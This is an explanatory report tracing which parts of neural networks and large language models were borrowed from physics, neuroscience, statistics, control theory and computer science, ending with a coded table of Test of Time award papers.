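The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for years that the usual histories credit the wrong people. In *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), he wrote that misleading accounts were easy to find, and that he had consulted the original papers and talked to the pioneers. His survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits Kelley and Bryson with the continuous method and Dreyfus with the simpler derivation. It credits Linnainmaa as apparently the first to describe the efficient version for arbitrary networks, and Werbos as the first to apply that version to neural networks, in 1981. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber complained that Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton had cited their own papers on backpropagation in a review and left out its inventors.

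Hinton wrote that press reports of his having invented backpropagation were "completely wrong", and that this was a rare case of an academic feeling he had received too much credit (quoted in Synced, 2020). Rumelhart said in 1995 that his group perhaps should have searched for precursors but had not known there were any. He also thought the earlier discoverers had not done much with the idea.

Liu distinguishes priority (who was first) from paternity (whose work the later work descends from). He credits Linnainmaa with priority only, Rumelhart with paternity only, and Werbos with both. The claim about Werbos's paternity is the weakest. Werbos believed that word of his method spread informally, and he remembered a stranger at a party describing it to him, but that does not show that it reached Rumelhart. Only paternity matters for the question of borrowing, because Schmidhuber's dates could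 all be right even if no ideas passed from control engineering into the 1986 paper.

### Identical detectors in shifted positions

Around 1960 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple cells, responded to light only in a particular place. Others responded to a feature such as an edge anywhere within a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a neural network called the *neocognitron*. One layer of units detected small features, the next responded if a feature appeared anywhere nearby, and further pairs of layers combined the results into larger shapes. Fukushima cited Hubel and Wiesel, so the idea clearly came from neuroscience.

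The neocognitron did not use backpropagation, but in 1989 LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a network with a similar layout to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. The network detects a feature by sliding one small grid of weights across the image and computing a weighted sum at each position, an operation called *convolution*. Every detector of that feature therefore has the same weights and differs only in the part of the image it covers.

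Gershman found that the original recordings contradict this assumption. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel reported that some simple cells had long, narrow central regions and others had large ones, and that the flanking regions were often lopsided. The cells responded to areas ranging from 4 to 10 degrees across, a wide spread given that the sharpest part of vision covers about 1 degree. In 1974 they reported that these areas grow larger away from the center of gaze, so even the average cell is not the same everywhere. Other properties of the cells, such as a preference for one eye, were never built into the networks.

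The false assumption made the method practical by reducing the number of weights the network had to learn. LeCun's first layer had 12 groups of 64 detectors, each of which looked at a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. With separate weights, the 768 detectors would have needed 768 × 25 = 19,200 weights. With shared weights, they needed 12 × 25 = 300, plus a threshold for each detector. The team had only 7,291 training digits, and having fewer weights made the network less likely to overfit them. Sharing also means that a network that has learned to detect a stroke in one corner can detect it in the others. The network misread 5% of new digits.

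This assumption came from the engineering problem, since a 7 is the same digit wherever it appears on an envelope. Fukushima's title described pattern recognition "unaffected by shift in position". Other people also arrived at shared weights without copying the visual cortex. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used them in 1986 in a small network that distinguished a T from a C, and Alexander Waibel and colleagues soon applied them to speech, where the shifts are in time.

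Convolution is a shared tool, long familiar in signal processing, and tying the weights together during training came from within machine learning. Neuroscience supplied the arrangement of small local detectors in a hierarchy, which is loose inspiration. Gershman's comparison does not refute that influence, but it shows that a faithful copy of the cortex would have worked less well with the data and computers of 1989.

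### Energy and magnets

Physics is a clearer case of direct import. In the *Ising model* of a magnet, each atom has a spin that points up or down, and each pair of spins has a coupling that favors either the same direction or opposite directions. In a *spin glass*, the couplings are a random mixture of both kinds, so the material has many stable arrangements of spins.

John Hopfield, a physicist who had moved into biology, realized in 1982 that such a material could act as a memory. He replaced the spins with units and the couplings with weights, and required the weight from unit *i* to unit *j* to equal the weight in the other direction. Leaving out thresholds, a *Hopfield network* then has the magnet's energy function,

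*E* = −Σ<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> *w<sub>ij</sub>* *s<sub>i</sub>* *s<sub>j</sub>*,

where each *s* is +1 or −1. Each unit in turn adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total, which can never raise the energy. The network therefore settles into a low-energy state, and one can store a memory by choosing weights that make it such a state.

The network stores the pattern (+1, +1, −1) by setting each weight to the product of the two units' values, which gives *w*<sub>12</sub> = 1, *w*<sub>13</sub> = −1 and *w*<sub>23</sub> = −1. The pattern's energy is −(1 + 1 + 1) = −3. Its mirror image, (−1, −1, +1), also has an energy of −3, and the other six states have an energy of +1. If the network starts from a damaged copy, (+1, −1, −1), the second unit receives 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so it switches to +1 and restores the pattern. The other two units each receive 0 and stay as they are.

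A Hopfield network can hold only about 15 patterns per 100 units, and it can get stuck in a poor state. Hinton and Sejnowski heard Hopfield speak at a meeting in Rochester in 1982, and others there remembered them leaving in excitement to work out an idea. In their *Boltzmann machine*, units switch at random, and at *temperature* *T* the network visits each state with the probability that physicists assign to a material in contact with heat:

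*P*(state) = *e*<sup>−*E*/*T*</sup> / *Z*.

*Z* is the normalizing constant, the sum of *e*<sup>−*E*/*T*</sup> over all states. In the example, with *T* = 1, the two low-energy states each contribute *e*<sup>3</sup>, or about 20.1, and the other six each contribute *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.37. *Z* is about 42.4, so the network spends about 47% of its time in the stored pattern, 47% in the mirror image and 5% elsewhere. At *T* = 4, the share of time spent elsewhere rises to 52%. Starting at a high temperature and lowering it slowly helps the network escape from poor states.

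Hopfield considered the temperature a minor addition, and said that he had cut it from his own paper for lack of space. He admired the learning rule, which could train hidden units:

Δ*w<sub>ij</sub>* = η(average of *s<sub>i</sub>s<sub>j</sub>* with data − average of *s<sub>i</sub>s<sub>j</sub>* running freely),

where η is a small step size. If the stored pattern is the only training example, the average of *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> with data is 1. Running freely at *T* = 1, the three-unit network averages about 0.93, so the rule raises *w*<sub>12</sub> by 0.07η. Larger networks have too many states to add up and must estimate both averages by random sampling. The difference between two noisy estimates is noisier still, which is why learning was so slow. Hinton nevertheless called it "the nicest piece of theory I'll ever do".

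The energy function and the Boltzmann distribution came directly from physics, with both equations unchanged. The learning rule was developed within machine learning, although it depends on the distribution. The physics may not have been needed for the energy function, because Robert Hummel and Steven Zucker, who worked on computer vision, had already pointed out in a 1981 technical report that symmetric networks have one. Few people noticed the report, while Hopfield's standing made physicists take the subject seriously. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, a neural network researcher, estimated that Hopfield and his early converts had brought in about a third of the people working in the field by 1986.

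### An import that researchers later dropped

In 2006, Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh used Boltzmann machines to help train deep networks, which were still hard to train because sensitivities shrank as they passed back through the layers. They used *restricted* Boltzmann machines, which have one visible layer, one hidden layer and no connections within either, so the program can update a whole layer at once. They trained one machine on images, treated its hidden layer as the data for a second machine, and repeated the process for further layers. This *layer-by-layer pretraining* gave the weights a good starting point, and a final round of training with the correct labels adjusted them. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the error was 1.25%, compared with about 1.5% for ordinary backpropagation.

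Researchers soon found that they could do without layer-by-layer pretraining. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory reached an error rate of 0.35% on the same handwritten digits with plain backpropagation, graphics processors and many distorted copies of the training images. In 2011 Xavier Glorot and colleagues showed that *rectified linear units*, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, removed most of the need for pretraining when labeled data was plentiful. These units have a slope of 1 for positive inputs, so they do not shrink the sensitivities passed back through the layers. The network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012 started from random weights, and within a few years layer-by-layer pretraining had almost disappeared. Today's language models are also pretrained, but backpropagation trains all their layers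 together.

| Part | Origin | Common today? |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of simple units | Loose inspiration from neuroscience | Yes, without on-off switches |
| Backpropagation | Independent rediscovery, using a shared tool | Yes |
| Hierarchy of local detectors | Loose inspiration from neuroscience | Yes, for images |
| Shared weights | Home-grown | Yes |
| Energy function and Boltzmann distribution for networks | Direct import from physics | Seldom in this form |
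| Boltzmann learning rule and layer-by-layer pretraining | Home-grown, built on the import | No |

The clearest direct import in the table is thus among the least used parts. It could still have contributed to present methods by affecting when they arrived. The 2006 result persuaded many people that deep networks were worth another try, and Hinton's students went on to build the winning network of 2012. That network used rectified linear units, which Vinod Nair and Hinton had promoted in 2010 as an improvement to restricted Boltzmann machines. But Cireşan's result suggests that faster chips would have made deep networks succeed within a few years anyway. The physics probably made that success come sooner, but little of it remains in the methods.

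### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote that they "used tools from physics" to develop methods that are the foundation of today's machine learning. It credited Hopfield with a memory that stores and reconstructs patterns, and Hinton with a method (the Boltzmann machine) that finds properties in data on its own. Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) named both neuroscience and the physics of atomic spins as inspirations.

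The neural network researcher Stephen Grossberg objected in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* that John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton had won the physics prize for models they did not discover. Against Hinton, he listed earlier work on backpropagation by Shun'ichi Amari, Werbos and Parker. That history is sound, but the Academy's description of Hinton's contribution fits the Boltzmann machine, not backpropagation. Werbos says Grossberg told him in the early 1970s that his method was either wrong or already known.

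The word "foundation" is harder to defend. It is fair as history, since the energy networks revived interest in the subject in the 1980s and again in 2006, but misleading as a description of what current systems compute, because they rely on backpropagation, which does not draw on the physics of magnets. The prize is good evidence that ideas from physics entered machine learning, but weak evidence that today's methods depend on them.

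## Language models: where their main parts came from

Like most neural networks, a large language model gets its weights through backpropagation, but its other main parts have separate histories. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is a good example to study because Moonshot published its weights and much of its design. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how their best models work, so this account may not fit those models in every detail.

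A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. According to Kimi (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and can take in a million tokens at once.

### Attention and the transformer

*Attention*, which lets a model draw on other words in a text while it works on one of them, began in machine translation. In 2014, neural translation programs used one network to compress a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and a second network to write the translation from that list. They did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the fixed length was the problem, so they kept a separate list for each source word.

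Before the program writes each word, a small network gives every source word a score *s<sub>j</sub>* for its relevance. The program turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average:

α<sub>*j*</sub> = *e*<sup>*s<sub>j</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *e*<sup>*s<sub>k</sub>*</sup>, *c* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> α<sub>*j*</sub> *h<sub>j</sub>*.

Three source words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The formula for the weights, called the *softmax*, is the Boltzmann distribution at a temperature of 1, with scores in place of negative energies. Every step is smooth, so backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest of the model.

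Attention raised the program's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8 on English-to-French translation. An older system built from many separately tuned parts still scored higher, at 33.3.

Despite the method's name, the 2014 paper gives little evidence that attention came from psychology. It cites no psychology, and the word "attention" appears in one short passage, as an intuitive description. Hassabis and colleagues did connect the method to research on how people direct attention toward their memories. The paper's title refers to alignment, the term translation researchers use for matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation. The closest earlier work that Bahdanau and his coauthors discussed was a 2013 program by Alex Graves that matched handwriting to letters. In an email that Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau recalled thinking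 of translation exercises at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between two texts. He also recalled that Bengio suggested the name "attention" late in the writing.

The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay gives psychology more credit. In *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, she wrote that psychology certainly inspired the spirit of attention in machine learning. But she found that image programs that look at one patch after another match human attention most closely, and that the kind of attention language models now use is a weaker match. She suggested that the  nearest counterpart in psychology to this newer kind may be priming, in which one word affects how people process the next.

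Language models use the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, called the *transformer*. Earlier translation programs had mostly added attention to recurrent networks, which read one word at a time. The transformer does without recurrence. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, and the program compares queries with keys to decide how to mix the values:

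Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup> / √*d*) *V*,

where *d* is the length of each query. If the entries are independent with a variance of 1 and *d* is 64, a typical score has a size of about 8. Dividing by √64 brings it back to about 1, which stops the softmax from putting nearly all its weight on one token and leaving almost no gradient to learn from.

Vaswani and his coauthors gave practical reasons for the design. A recurrent network cannot start on a word before it has finished the previous one, so it wastes much of a chip's capacity to do thousands of calculations at once. It also takes 999 steps to carry information from the first word of a text to the thousandth, whereas attention takes one. On English-to-German translation, the transformer scored 28.4, against 26.4 for the best earlier combination of models, and used less than a third of the computation.

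The transformer came from within machine learning, where researchers found the bottleneck in their own programs and removed it with parts they already had. One of its few parts that resembled something from another field was a set of sine and cosine waves that marked each word's position. Vaswani and colleagues found that learned markers worked about as well, and Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3 has no position markers.

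### Residual connections and experts

Each layer of a transformer adds its input to its output. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced this *residual connection*, *y* = *x* + *F*(*x*), to fix a problem with deep image networks. A 56-layer network fit its training images worse than a 20-layer one, which overfitting could not explain. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input along unchanged, but training did not find that solution. With a residual connection, training only needs to bring *F* to zero for a layer to pass its input along.

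Going from 18 to 34 layers raised an ordinary network's error from 27.9% to 28.5%. With residual connections, the same change cut the error from 27.9% to 25.0%.

Kaiming He and colleagues compared their method to multigrid solvers, which numerical analysts use to solve physical equations by repeatedly correcting a rough solution. The comparison may have encouraged them, but neural networks with shortcuts around layers were already decades old. In the same year, another group published "highway networks", whose shortcuts had adjustable gates. So the idea would almost certainly have appeared without numerical analysis.

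K3 replaces the plain sum with what Moonshot calls attention residuals. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that each layer draws selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all equally. This applies attention to the layers of a network as well as to the words of a text, so the idea came from within machine learning. Raschka puts the training overhead at about 4%, for a small but consistent gain.

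K3 also uses a *mixture of experts*. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called a router scores many groups of weights, called experts, and uses only those with the highest scores. K3 activates 16 of 896 experts for each token. Nvidia's model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) activates 22 of 512, and so uses 55 billion of its 550 billion weights at a time. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed the design in 1991. They adapted mixture models from statistics, which treat data as coming from several overlapping groups. Using only a few experts at a time, and keeping the router from overloading some of them, were later additions from within machine learning.

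### State-space layers

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a million tokens make about 500 billion pairs. Control engineers have a cheaper way to keep track of the past. In the *state-space* equations that Rudolf Kalman made standard around 1960, a short list of numbers, the state *h*, holds everything about a system's past that matters for its future:

*h<sub>t</sub>* = *A h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *B x<sub>t</sub>*, *y<sub>t</sub>* = *C h<sub>t</sub>*.

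For an aircraft, *x* might be the pilot's commands, *h* its position and speed, and *y* the instrument readings. In a language model, *x* comes from the current token, and training determines the values of *A*, *B* and *C*. If the state is a single number and *A* is 0.9, a token's effect on the state falls to 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, of its initial size after ten more tokens. The state stays the same size however long the text is, so computation increases only in proportion to the text's length.

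Albert Gu and colleagues built S4, a practical network layer, from these equations in 2021. Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, lets each token affect how much of the state the model keeps. *CLASP* (2026), a paper on the security of such models, traces Mamba to both control theory and recurrent neural networks. The equations came directly from control theory, a distant field, while recurrent networks already had ways to control what to forget. Gu's work also built on a 2019 memory unit that came out of neuroscience research on how groups of neurons might store recent events.

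The Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba layers with a smaller number of attention layers. Nvidia reports that one of them, Ultra, produces text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast as three other open models of similar accuracy. The figures do not isolate the effect of Mamba, because the models also differ in size and Nvidia ran its own model on different software. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a small model from November 2026 with 29 Mamba layers and 7 attention layers.

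K3 uses a close relative, *linear attention*, in 69 of its 93 layers. These layers keep a fixed-size table *M* that links keys to values, and they update it with the *delta rule*:

*M* ← *M* + β(*v* − *Mk*)*k*<sup>T</sup>.

If the table returns 0.2 for a key of length 1, and the new value is 1 and β is 0.5, then the stored value moves to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. This is Widrow and Hoff's error-correcting rule, which now runs inside the model each time a token arrives. The two lines of work have partly merged. According to *Kimi Linear*, which introduced K3's version of the rule, the update in that version relies on a kind of matrix that S4 also used.

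*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a comparison from a course at ETH Zurich, reports a perplexity of 15.0 for a linear model called Gated DeltaNet and 15.2 for ordinary attention. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

Both kinds of layer are now common in open models, but not universal. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes Solar Open 2, which has three of Kimi's linear layers for every ordinary attention layer. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) lists several releases from September and October that instead save computation by restricting attention to nearby or selected tokens. Hybrid models such as Solar Open 2 keep some attention because a fixed-size state cannot store every detail of a long text.

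### Predicting the next token

A language model is trained with a penalty of −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 2 bits for *p* = 1/4 and 0 for *p* = 1. Claude Shannon used the same quantity in his theory of communication at Bell Labs. In 1951 he had people guess the next letter of a text, and estimated that printed English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Speech researchers at IBM took up word prediction in the 1970s, and Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to do it in 2003.

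Statisticians can also claim credit for the penalty. In *No Intelligence Without Statistics*, Fokoué (2025) points out that minimizing it is the same as maximum likelihood, which R. A. Fisher formalized in 1922, and concludes that the core of AI has always been statistical. He is right about the penalty, but he doesn't distinguish shared tools from direct imports. Maximum likelihood can fit almost any model to data, and it doesn't imply that a language model should contain attention.

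Linguistics contributed less than one might expect. In the 1950s, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that a word's meaning is reflected in the words around it. This *distributional hypothesis* helps explain why a model that only predicts text learns that "doctor" and "nurse" are related. It also loosely inspired earlier methods that represented words by counting their neighbors. But the 2003 network learned similar representations as a by-product of prediction, without any linguistic theory built in.

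The method for cutting text into tokens has a much clearer source, file compression. Bahdanau and colleagues had limited their program to the 30,000 most common words in each language, and it scored 26.8 on all sentences but 34.2 on those without unknown words. Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch solved the problem of unknown words in 2015 with *byte-pair encoding*, a compression algorithm that Philip Gage had published in 1994. The algorithm finds the most frequent pair of neighboring symbols, replaces it with a new symbol, and repeats.

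In "banana bandana", the pair *a*-*n* occurs four times, so the first merge creates "an". Merging *b* with "an" and then "an" with *a* turns the first word into "ban" and "ana", and the second into "ban", "d" and "ana". This reduces thirteen letters to five tokens, and the program can still spell out a word it has never seen. Sennrich and his coauthors changed the algorithm only slightly, by stopping merges at word boundaries and saving the list of merges to apply to new text. The algorithm is one of the clearest direct imports in a language model, and it came from a nearby field.

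### Optimizers

An *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. The basic one, *stochastic gradient descent*, uses a small random batch of examples to estimate the gradient *g<sub>t</sub>* and takes a step against it:

*w*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *w<sub>t</sub>* − η<sub>*t*</sub> *g<sub>t</sub>*.

Fokoué traces the theory to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, statisticians who showed in 1951 how to home in on a target when every measurement is noisy. Their proof requires step sizes that add up to infinity but whose squares have a finite sum, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first condition lets the search travel any distance, and the second makes the effect of the noise die out. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, used steps that don't meet the second condition. After a short warm-up, they shrink in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t*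 is the step number, and the squares, 1/*t*, add up to infinity. Training stops after a set number of steps, so the theorem was never a strict guide to it.

*Momentum* replaces the latest gradient with a running total that fades over time, *m* ← μ*m* + *g*. With μ = 0.95, a gradient that keeps pointing the same way builds up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times its size, while gradients that keep reversing cancel out. The Soviet mathematician Boris Polyak published the method in 1964 and compared it to a heavy ball rolling downhill. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used the same term in their 1986 backpropagation paper without citing him, so they may have rediscovered it. Yurii Nesterov's improved version from 1983 did come from optimization, and *MuonGS* (2026) still uses it.

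*Adam*, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, also divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 then moves about as fast as one with a steady gradient of 10. Adam came from within machine learning, although it built on a method from optimization theory. Vaswani and colleagues used it to train the transformer.

K3's optimizer is a version of *Muon*, which Keller Jordan and collaborators developed in 2024. Most of a network's weights form tables, or matrices, and a few directions often dominate the update to a matrix. Muon gives every direction about the same strength. Numerical analysts had a fast way to do this with nothing but matrix multiplication, the *Newton–Schulz iteration*. In its simplest form, it changes each direction's strength *x* by

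*x* ← 1.5*x* − 0.5*x*<sup>3</sup>.

A strength of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87 and then 0.98 in three steps. A strength of 0.1 rises only to 0.15 in one step, so weak directions take longer. Jordan therefore chose different coefficients that lift weak directions quickly but leave the strengths only roughly equal. The faster rise is worth the lost precision in training, though it would not be in numerical analysis.

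The Muon optimizer came out of a contest to train small models as quickly as possible. Shortly before, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested using the Newton-Schulz iteration in optimizers. Competing on a single, quickly measured score evidently did not keep the participants from using numerical analysis, at least once someone had pointed to the right tool.

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports training a trillion-weight model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the error. Moonshot had to add its own fix because attention scores tended to grow too large under the Muon optimizer. *Motif 3* (2026) adopted both the optimizer and the fix.

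### Scaling laws

In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, both trained as theoretical physicists, measured how a language model's average penalty *L* falls as the number of weights *N* grows. With enough data and training, they found a power law:

*L* ∝ *N*<sup>−0.076</sup>.

Doubling the number of weights multiplies the penalty by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.95. The pattern held across many model sizes, so companies could use small experiments to predict whether a much larger model would be worth its cost.

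Physicists mainly brought a way of working to this subject. They plotted a few large-scale quantities against each other, looked for a simple relation and ignored the details of the network. Kaplan and his colleagues compared their findings to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its molecules. No equation came from physics, though, and many fields use power laws. The idea didn't depend on physicists either, since a team at Baidu had reported similar curves in 2017 and researchers at Bell Labs had extrapolated learning curves in 1993.

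The first scaling laws also needed correcting. For ten times as much computation, Kaplan's team recommended 5.5 times as many weights and only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind ran more experiments, the usual method in machine learning, and found that weights and text should grow by about the same factor, a little over 3.

### Learning from preferences

After this first stage of training, companies adjust the model toward answers that people like. People find it hard to grade an answer on an absolute scale, but easier to say which of two is better. The *Bradley-Terry formula*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*,

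*P*(A preferred to B) = *e<sup>a</sup>* / (*e<sup>a</sup>* + *e<sup>b</sup>*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a*−*b*)</sup>).

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

The formula belongs to a long line of work in *psychometrics*, the measurement of mental qualities. The psychologist Louis Thurstone used paired comparisons and a slightly different curve in 1927 to measure how serious people considered different crimes. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the same formula as Bradley and Terry, for ranking chess players. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived a version for any number of options in 1959 from an assumption about how people choose. Luce's version has the same form as the softmax, so the same formula reached language models through physics, psychology and statistics.

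In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip they preferred. They trained a network, the *reward model*, to give each clip a score that fit the answers, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the robot's score. The import is easy to establish because they cited the outside work, by Bradley and Terry and by Luce, and used its formula.

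For a language model, the penalty on each comparison is −ln *P* for the answer that the person preferred. If the reward model scores that answer 1 point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores it 1 point lower, the penalty is 1.31. Direct preference optimization, a 2023 method, applies the same formula to the language model itself and needs no separate reward model.

The formula gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or two groups with opposite tastes. Psychologists had studied such patterns long before anyone trained a reward model.

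### Making models fast

Engineers designed graphics processors to draw video games, which requires doing the same simple calculation for many pixels at once. Neural networks also repeat a simple calculation across many weights, and by 2010 researchers were training them on these chips. Vaswani and colleagues trained the transformer on only eight of them.

These chips often spend more time moving numbers than calculating with them. Ordinary attention stores a score for every pair of tokens, which makes a table of 10 billion entries for 100,000 tokens. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues published *FlashAttention*, which works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory and never stores the whole table. It gives the same answer, apart from rounding. Computer scientists had used such blocks for decades to speed up matrix calculations. The idea that came from within machine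 learning was to combine them with a running version of the softmax.

While a model writes, it also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Early systems reserved one continuous stretch of memory for the longest possible answer, so most of the space stayed empty. Operating systems had solved the same problem in the 1960s with *paging*, which divides memory into small blocks and keeps a table of where each one is. Woosuk Kwon and colleagues applied paging to language models in 2023 in a program called vLLM, and reported that it could serve two to four times as many requests. Kimi wrote new code so that vLLM could handle K3's linear attention.

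Storing numbers with fewer digits saves time too. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly with 4-bit numbers and used *stochastic rounding*, an old technique from numerical analysis. It rounds 2.3 up to 3 with 30% probability and down to 2 otherwise, so the results average 2.3. On average, the training error was less than 0.4% higher than with 16-bit numbers.

### Near and far origins

| Part | Origin | Near or far |
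|---|---|---|
| Attention and the transformer | Home-grown, from alignment in machine translation | – |
| Residual connections | Home-grown | – |
| Mixture of experts | Home-grown, built on mixture models from statistics | Near |
| State-space layers | Direct import from control engineering, with home-grown forgetting | Far |
| Next-token prediction | Direct import from information theory | Borderline |
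| Distributional hypothesis | Loose inspiration from linguistics | Far |
| Byte-pair encoding | Direct import from data compression | Near |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Direct import from statistics | Near |
| Momentum | Direct import from optimization, or independent rediscovery | Near |
| Adam | Home-grown | – |
| Muon's matrix iteration | Direct import from numerical analysis | Near |
| Scaling laws | Home-grown, with a shared tool and several physicists | – |
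| Reward models | Direct import from statistics and psychometrics | Both |
| Graphics processors | Hardware from the video game industry | Near |
| Memory-aware attention | Direct import of block methods from computer science, with a home-grown softmax | Near |
| Paged memory | Direct import from operating systems | Near |

Information theory is borderline because Shannon was working on communications engineering, but computer scientists have long treated his theory as their own. Numerical analysis counts as a near field for similar reasons.

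Since 2015, researchers have borrowed mostly from near fields, taking byte-pair encoding, block methods, paging and Muon's iteration from computer science and numerical analysis. The state-space equations are the only clear direct import from a far field in that period, though preference learning has roots in both near and far fields. One likely reason is that the obstacles had become vocabulary, memory and speed, which computer scientists had already dealt with in other programs.

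These methods were also old when machine learning adopted them. Byte-pair encoding had existed for 21 years, and paging and the state-space equations for about 60. Researchers looked for them, or recognized that they were useful, after a specific problem had appeared in machine learning. Such imports may have depended less on unusual insight than on someone knowing both the problem and the old solution.

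Distant fields contributed more to the foundations of language models than to their recent additions. The units in these models came from a theory of nerve cells, and the central problem of reinforcement learning came from psychology. The table omits both because they predate language models, so it understates how much a 2026 model draws on distant sciences.

The transformer is the strongest candidate for the largest single advance, and it came from within machine learning. Linear and state-space layers can now do much of what attention does, so other designs might eventually have got as far, but for several years nothing else scaled as well. The other main candidate is the graphics processor, which was developed outside machine learning, for video games. Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer around what these chips do well. If hardware counts as an advance, the graphics processor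 may have been the largest.

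## Counting the imported share of major advances

Reinforcement learning, diffusion models and the perceptron are famous partly because their ideas came from other fields, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often major machine learning advances do. An estimate needs a list of advances that other people chose for reasons unrelated to where the ideas came from.

The count also needs a definition of "import" that could give a low number. Fokoué divides AI into nine parts and assigns all nine to statistics. He describes a deep network as a stack of generalized linear models, which statisticians introduced in 1972, and says a reinforcement learning program carries out a series of hypothesis tests. By that standard, almost every advance is an import from a nearby field, whatever its inventors had read.

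The count below is this report's own. It uses the Test of Time awards, which the three main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) give to papers from about ten years earlier that have had a lasting influence. It includes every winner, but no runners-up, from 2017 through 2025 for NeurIPS, from 2017 through 2026 for ICML, and from 2024, when ICLR gave its first award, through 2026 for ICLR. These 24 papers come from conferences held between 2007 and 2016.

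The award committees were not looking for borrowed ideas. To find the latest ICML winner, an organizer of the 2016 conference drew up a shortlist of eight papers based on citations and reputation, then consulted specialists (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*).

### The coding

Each paper gets one code, for the main step it took beyond earlier work on the same problem. For example, the main step in the 2016 paper on asynchronous reinforcement learning was to run many copies of a learning program in parallel. The paper is coded as home-grown, even though the problem of learning from reward had come from psychology long before.

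Lin Xiao's 2009 paper on dual averaging is easy to count as an import. It adapted an optimization method by Yurii Nesterov, and Xiao called it "a simple extension of his paper", according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft Research's Lin Xiao earns Test of Time award at NeurIPS*. Faster R-CNN, which finds objects in photographs, is just as easy to count as an advance from within machine learning. Earlier detectors had become so fast that proposing which regions to examine was now the slow part, according to NeurIPS's *Test of Time Award*. The researchers trained a network to propose the regions too.

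An asterisk marks a paper that another coder could reasonably classify differently in a way that would change a total.

| Award | Paper | Outside source | Origin | Field | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2017 | Learned knowledge in tree search for Go* | None | Home-grown | – | Combined two methods that AI researchers already used |
| ICML 2018 | One network for several language tasks | None | Home-grown | – | Shared weights among tasks |
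| ICML 2019 | Online dictionary learning* | Stochastic approximation | Direct import | Near | Fit an existing model from a stream of examples |
| ICML 2020 | Gaussian process bandits | Experimental design | Direct import | Near | Used a statistical measure of what a trial reveals |
| ICML 2021 | Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* | Langevin's equation | Direct import | Far | Added the equation's noise to gradient descent |
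| ICML 2022 | Poisoning attacks on support vector machines | Computer security | Loose inspiration | Near | Imagined an attacker who tampers with training data |
| ICML 2023 | Fair representations | Anti-discrimination law | Loose inspiration | Far | Law suggested the goal but not the method |
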